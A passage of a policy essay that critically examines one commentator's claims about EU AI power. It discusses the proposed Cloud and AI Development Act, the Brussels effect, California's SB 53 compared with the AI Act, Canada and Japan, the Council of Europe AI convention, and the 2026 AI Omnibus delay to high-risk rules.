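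The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described CADA as a proposal on 18 November. Parliament had a draft report by then, and one dispute was whether to extend the mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services. Connect Europe, which represents large telecoms companies, urged caution about this extension, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. Governments and regulated industries have already begun to weigh sovereignty when they award cloud contracts, industry executives say in The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026).

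Opponents say the law would be expensive and keep Europeans from the best tools. Peters (2026), in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, presents a study that puts the cost at six times the Commission's estimate. Peters writes for CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, so the number deserves some suspicion, although the Commission has its own reasons to estimate low. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* warns that CADA could cut Europe off from the best American AI in cybersecurity, intelligence and defence, where second-best systems do the most harm.

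Both objections depend on how much work governments put in the upper levels. The Commission expects only a small share of public-sector work to need the strictest level, according to techUK. RUSI doubts that the share will stay small, because a minister would find it hard to defend putting any national security work below the top level. Washington can itself withdraw access to American AI, as it did with Anthropic's models nine days after the Commission presented the package. A government that relies on a somewhat weaker European system can at least count on keeping access to it.

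The companies with the most money to build new data centres are American, and faster permits would help them as much as anyone. Connect Europe (2026), which supports CADA overall, warns that a few large companies could crowd out smaller projects in the acceleration zones. Its members have an interest in saying so, because they want help for their own networks and data centres, but the concern is reasonable. Europe could triple its data centre capacity and own a smaller share of it than before. Most of the advanced chips in those data centres would also be foreign, since Europe can't yet manufacture the best AI chips.

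CADA also shows how slowly Europe moves. Draghi recommended such a law in 2024, the Commission proposed it in 2026, and the goal is to reach the capacity Europe needs by 2035. Meanwhile, the four American companies plan to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as they did in 2024. Some of Europe's delay comes from getting 27 governments and a parliament to agree on a law, and that is hard to speed up without giving up the deliberation that Vanberghen values in Europe's approach.

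The package is meant to create European suppliers and customers for them, whereas Vanberghen relies mainly on the AI Act. The Commission says in its explanatory memorandum for CADA that the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

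## Regulation as a source of European power: the Brussels effect

Even so, the AI Act could give Europe power over AI if companies and governments elsewhere follow it. Vanberghen thinks many already do. She writes in Modern Diplomacy that Europe "often writes the global rulebook without receiving recognition for doing so", and she attributes this to the Brussels effect.

### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. A foreign company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If making a separate European version would be expensive, the company may apply the same rules everywhere, so customers in Brazil or Kenya also get a product designed to meet EU rules. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes Bradford as writing that "market forces alone are often sufficient" to turn an EU standard into a global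 one.

She thinks this happens only under five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies won't give it up.
- The regulator has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise a company could follow another country's stricter rules and satisfy the EU along the way.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while investors can take their capital to another country.
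- Companies can't cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

The GDPR met these conditions well. Many multinationals found it more efficient to adopt its standards across their operations than to manage different privacy rules in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*.

The AI Act meets the last condition only in part. A developer can't cheaply train a second large model for Europe, so requirements that affect training may change the product for everyone. But the developer can tell only European users that they are talking to a machine, or withhold a feature from Europe. While the Act was still a proposal, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* predicted a moderate effect, and only on some kinds of system. The clearest case was AI in products such as cars and medical devices, which foreign manufacturers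 would have to adapt to keep exporting to Europe.

Bradford separates this commercial process, the de facto Brussels effect, from a de jure one, in which other governments copy EU law. The first can lead to the second, since a company that already follows EU rules may lobby its own government to impose them on its local rivals. Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* observes that people now use "Brussels effect" for almost any influence the EU has on lawmaking elsewhere.

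Vanberghen uses the term in this loose sense. Her examples are all governments, although companies might have been better ones. Privacy Laws & Business, for instance, cites Anthropic as a company that voluntarily extends EU rules to its global operations.

### California's AI law

At the Financial Times AI Summit in London, Vanberghen told her fellow panellists that "California's new AI Bill" was modelled on the AI Act. One of them froze briefly in surprise, which she took as a sign of how little credit Europe gets.

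She doesn't name the bill, but she almost certainly meant SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Newsom signed several other AI bills that autumn, but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) identifies SB 53 as the most notable for developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models.

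The two laws overlap in places, but they regulate different things:

| | SB 53 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies that supply or use many kinds of AI system in the EU, and developers of general-purpose models |
| Harm in view | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, including everyday harm such as unfair hiring |
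| Prohibited uses | None | Several, including social scoring |
| Safety plans of leading developers | Published, with redactions | Disclosed privately to a regulator |

The last row follows a comparison in *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. He presents public disclosure as an improvement on the EU's approach, and says a separate duty to report dangerous deception by AI systems is a world first.

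California's law is also much lighter. It requires developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard they must meet. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill.

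The best evidence for Vanberghen's claim is in that analysis, which states that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". SB 1047 was an earlier, stricter bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Their report cites the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but California's threshold is ten times higher.

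The AI Act was therefore one influence among several, and probably a minor one. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators credit the Working Group and don't mention the EU. Wiener also describes the bill as turning AI companies' voluntary commitments into law. "Modelled on" is too strong, which may explain the panellist's surprise.

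Colorado would have been a better example. Its AI Act, as Latham & Watkins explain, regulates "high-risk" systems according to their use, which is much closer to the European design. Newsom also made a rather European argument when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. But SB 53 still targets developers by the size of their models. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, so the states seem to be developing their own template.

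### Canada and Japan

Vanberghen also claims that lawmakers elsewhere, "from Canada to Japan", are basing their AI rules on Europe's. Canada had a bill with some resemblance to the AI Act, which would have placed duties on "high-impact" systems, but it never passed, and she and Gold described it as stalled in their May 2025 article. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation on its own. He may have been leaving room for common international rules, but he was not promising a Canadian AI Act.

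Japan is an even weaker example of the Brussels effect. Its parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote AI research and use. Under the law, companies should cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give guidance. The law has no list of banned or high-risk systems and no fines. Japanese drafters surely studied the EU's AI Act, but they seem to have decided against adopting most of it.

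CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that policymakers outside Europe tend to borrow the EU's language about "trustworthy AI" without adopting its rules. They find the AI Act complicated and costly, and prefer lighter rules for particular sectors. This describes Japan fairly well. CEPA accepts that this could change. A fatal accident with an autonomous vehicle might send governments looking for a ready-made law such as the AI Act. A few large companies might also decide to build everything to EU specifications, which would bind their suppliers too.

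Some evidence supports Vanberghen's view. Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in February 2025, and the EU arguably tried to influence its negotiation, according to Network Law Review. But the convention is much looser than the AI Act, and signing it does not commit a country to the EU's rules.

### A neutral player with a treaty

Vanberghen rejects the saying that America innovates, China replicates and Europe regulates. She wants Europe to go beyond regulation and shape the purpose of AI so that it serves people. She also warns against "high-tech narcissism", the belief that technological progress and human progress are the same. Laws can help shape AI's purpose by banning some uses or making them too expensive to be worthwhile, but they can't make anyone build the hospital software or climate model that Europeans would prefer. Europe needs companies and public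 buyers with money to spend to get those built.

She also calls Europe "a neutral player" that promotes a collective vision instead of a national one. "Collective" is fair, since EU laws need the agreement of many governments, but "neutral" is harder to defend. Most EU countries are NATO allies of the United States, which places them in one of the two camps she sees forming. In June 2026 the EU also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips, largely to rely less on China. Joining makes sense because the EU buys nearly all its magnets from Chinese suppliers, but it also makes China less likely to accept the EU as an impartial mediator.

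Washington doesn't regard the EU as neutral either. The Brussels Times describes how American politicians came to see Brussels less as a global standard-setter than as a hostile regulator that targets American companies. Meanwhile, the Gulf states are competing for the neutral role. They present themselves as an AI hub where rival blocs can all operate, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*, and they have more freedom to do so because they don't ask visitors to follow strict rules. ECFR finds that the AI Act fits poorly with their desire for speed and their rulers' preference for central control, but still recommends it as a shared basis for cooperation between Europe and the Gulf.

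Europe could be neutral in the narrower sense that the AI Act sets the same duties for French, American and Chinese companies. A government that distrusts both superpowers might find that attractive. CADA would weaken this neutrality for government cloud contracts, because a supplier's eligibility would depend partly on who controls it.

When the moderator in London asked whether a treaty on AI was possible, Vanberghen "wholeheartedly agreed". Her article doesn't mention that a treaty much like the one she wants, with a shared framework for domestic rules, already exists. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan and the United States helped negotiate it, but China did not.

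GPPi (2026) explains that the convention is so general because its negotiators feared that detailed rules would soon be out of date and would deter countries from signing. They settled on principles such as transparency, accountability and access to remedies, which governments can adapt as the technology changes. Vanberghen's treaty would face the same trade-off. Many countries could join if it let them all keep their own rules, but few would have to change anything. Stricter requirements would probably deter the United States and China from joining, and their companies build the most advanced systems.

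Her proposed treaty also fits awkwardly with the Brussels effect. If Europe sets the world's rules, it has little need for a framework that protects everyone else's. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other in a more cooperative and open-ended way. Vanberghen's proposal belongs with experimentalist governance, which is the more modest idea and better fits the record in California, Canada and Japan.

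### Stopping the clock

In the same article of 14 November 2025, Vanberghen dismisses rumours that the EU would "stop the clock" on the AI Act. The phrase came from a public campaign in which nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked on 3 July for a two-year "clock-stop" on certain duties, particularly those for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier refused the next day, saying "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025).

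By September the Commission had narrowed its wording. Yvo Volman, one of its directors, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). That left room for a partial delay, which the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus on 19 November, five days after Vanberghen's article. The rules for high-risk systems would apply six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after the Commission confirmed that companies had the technical standards or guidance they needed to comply. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the proposal also set final dates, after which the rules would apply even if the standards were not ready.

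Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. They dropped the link to standards and made the final dates fixed. The Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

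| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

In her defence, Vanberghen could say that the EU never paused the Act as a whole. The bans stayed in force, as did the duties for general-purpose models, which the omnibus did not change, according to a timeline by SAIG. She had also written that the rollout would continue "with flexibility as standards evolve", which is close to what the Commission proposed.

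But the rumours had some basis. The executives had asked for a two-year delay, and they got sixteen months for one group of high-risk systems and twelve for the other. Vanberghen singles out the duties on these systems when she explains what the Act does.

The delay also has a lasting effect. Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded?* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version without meeting those rules. Nobody has yet defined a "significant" change.

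Besides postponing parts of the Act, the omnibus weakened it in some places and strengthened it in others. It exempts AI in machinery from most of the high-risk requirements, because sectoral safety law already covers it, and narrows the definition of a safety component. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and gives the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

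### A lighter rulebook

Vanberghen praises the AI Act as "the global benchmark" for transparency, accountability and risk management. In the same passage, she says the EU should lighten its rulebook to stay agile, and cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report in support. Draghi went further in September 2025, when he called for a pause to the high-risk rules. Two months later, Vanberghen said that kind of delay wasn't coming.

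Her two positions are compatible if "lighter" means less duplication. A manufacturer of industrial robots could prove the same thing once instead of under two laws without making people near the robots less safe. The positions are harder to reconcile if the EU also relaxes or postpones protections. In Bradford's theory, the Brussels effect requires EU rules to be stricter than other countries' and companies to expect enforcement. A company that believes the EU will postpone the deadline again has less reason to redesign its products, in Europe or anywhere else. Csernatoni warned in May 2025, before the omnibus, that the EU's turn to deregulation risked eroding its credibility as a norm-setter.

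Defenders of the delay can reasonably argue that companies would have struggled to comply in August 2026 without the standards that tell them how, and that a law nobody can follow is a poor model for other countries. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, regulation has to be good to be influential as a model, so spending sixteen months making the rules workable could help them spread. But foreign governments will have to wait until at least 2028 to see how the high-risk rules work in practice. Some will legislate before then, and California's law is already in force.

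### Rules without an industry

Other critics doubt that rules can make up for a weak industry. Fidato and Lonardo (2025), in *The foreign affairs aspects of the Artificial Intelligence Policy*, conclude that EU institutions hope regulation will eventually make Europe competitive in AI, but that this is not happening. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, still counts Europe among the three leading powers in digital governance, with the United States and China, but wants it to move beyond exporting regulation and turn its regulatory strength into what a summary of the essay on Stanford University's website calls "strategic capability".

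The best reply on Vanberghen's behalf is that the Brussels effect never depended on European producers. Most of the companies the GDPR affected were American, but it spread because they wanted European customers. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and few AI developers would want to give them up.

But the Brussels effect works only while suppliers need the European market more than Europeans need a particular supplier. Buyers of most medical devices or hiring software can choose a competitor that complies. The most capable AI models may come from only two or three suppliers, all American, and a developer could delay a release in Europe or threaten to withhold it. The EU would then have to choose between enforcing its rules and getting the model for its hospitals and cyber defences. That choice would be easier if the EU had a good European model to fall back on, even one some way behind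 the best.
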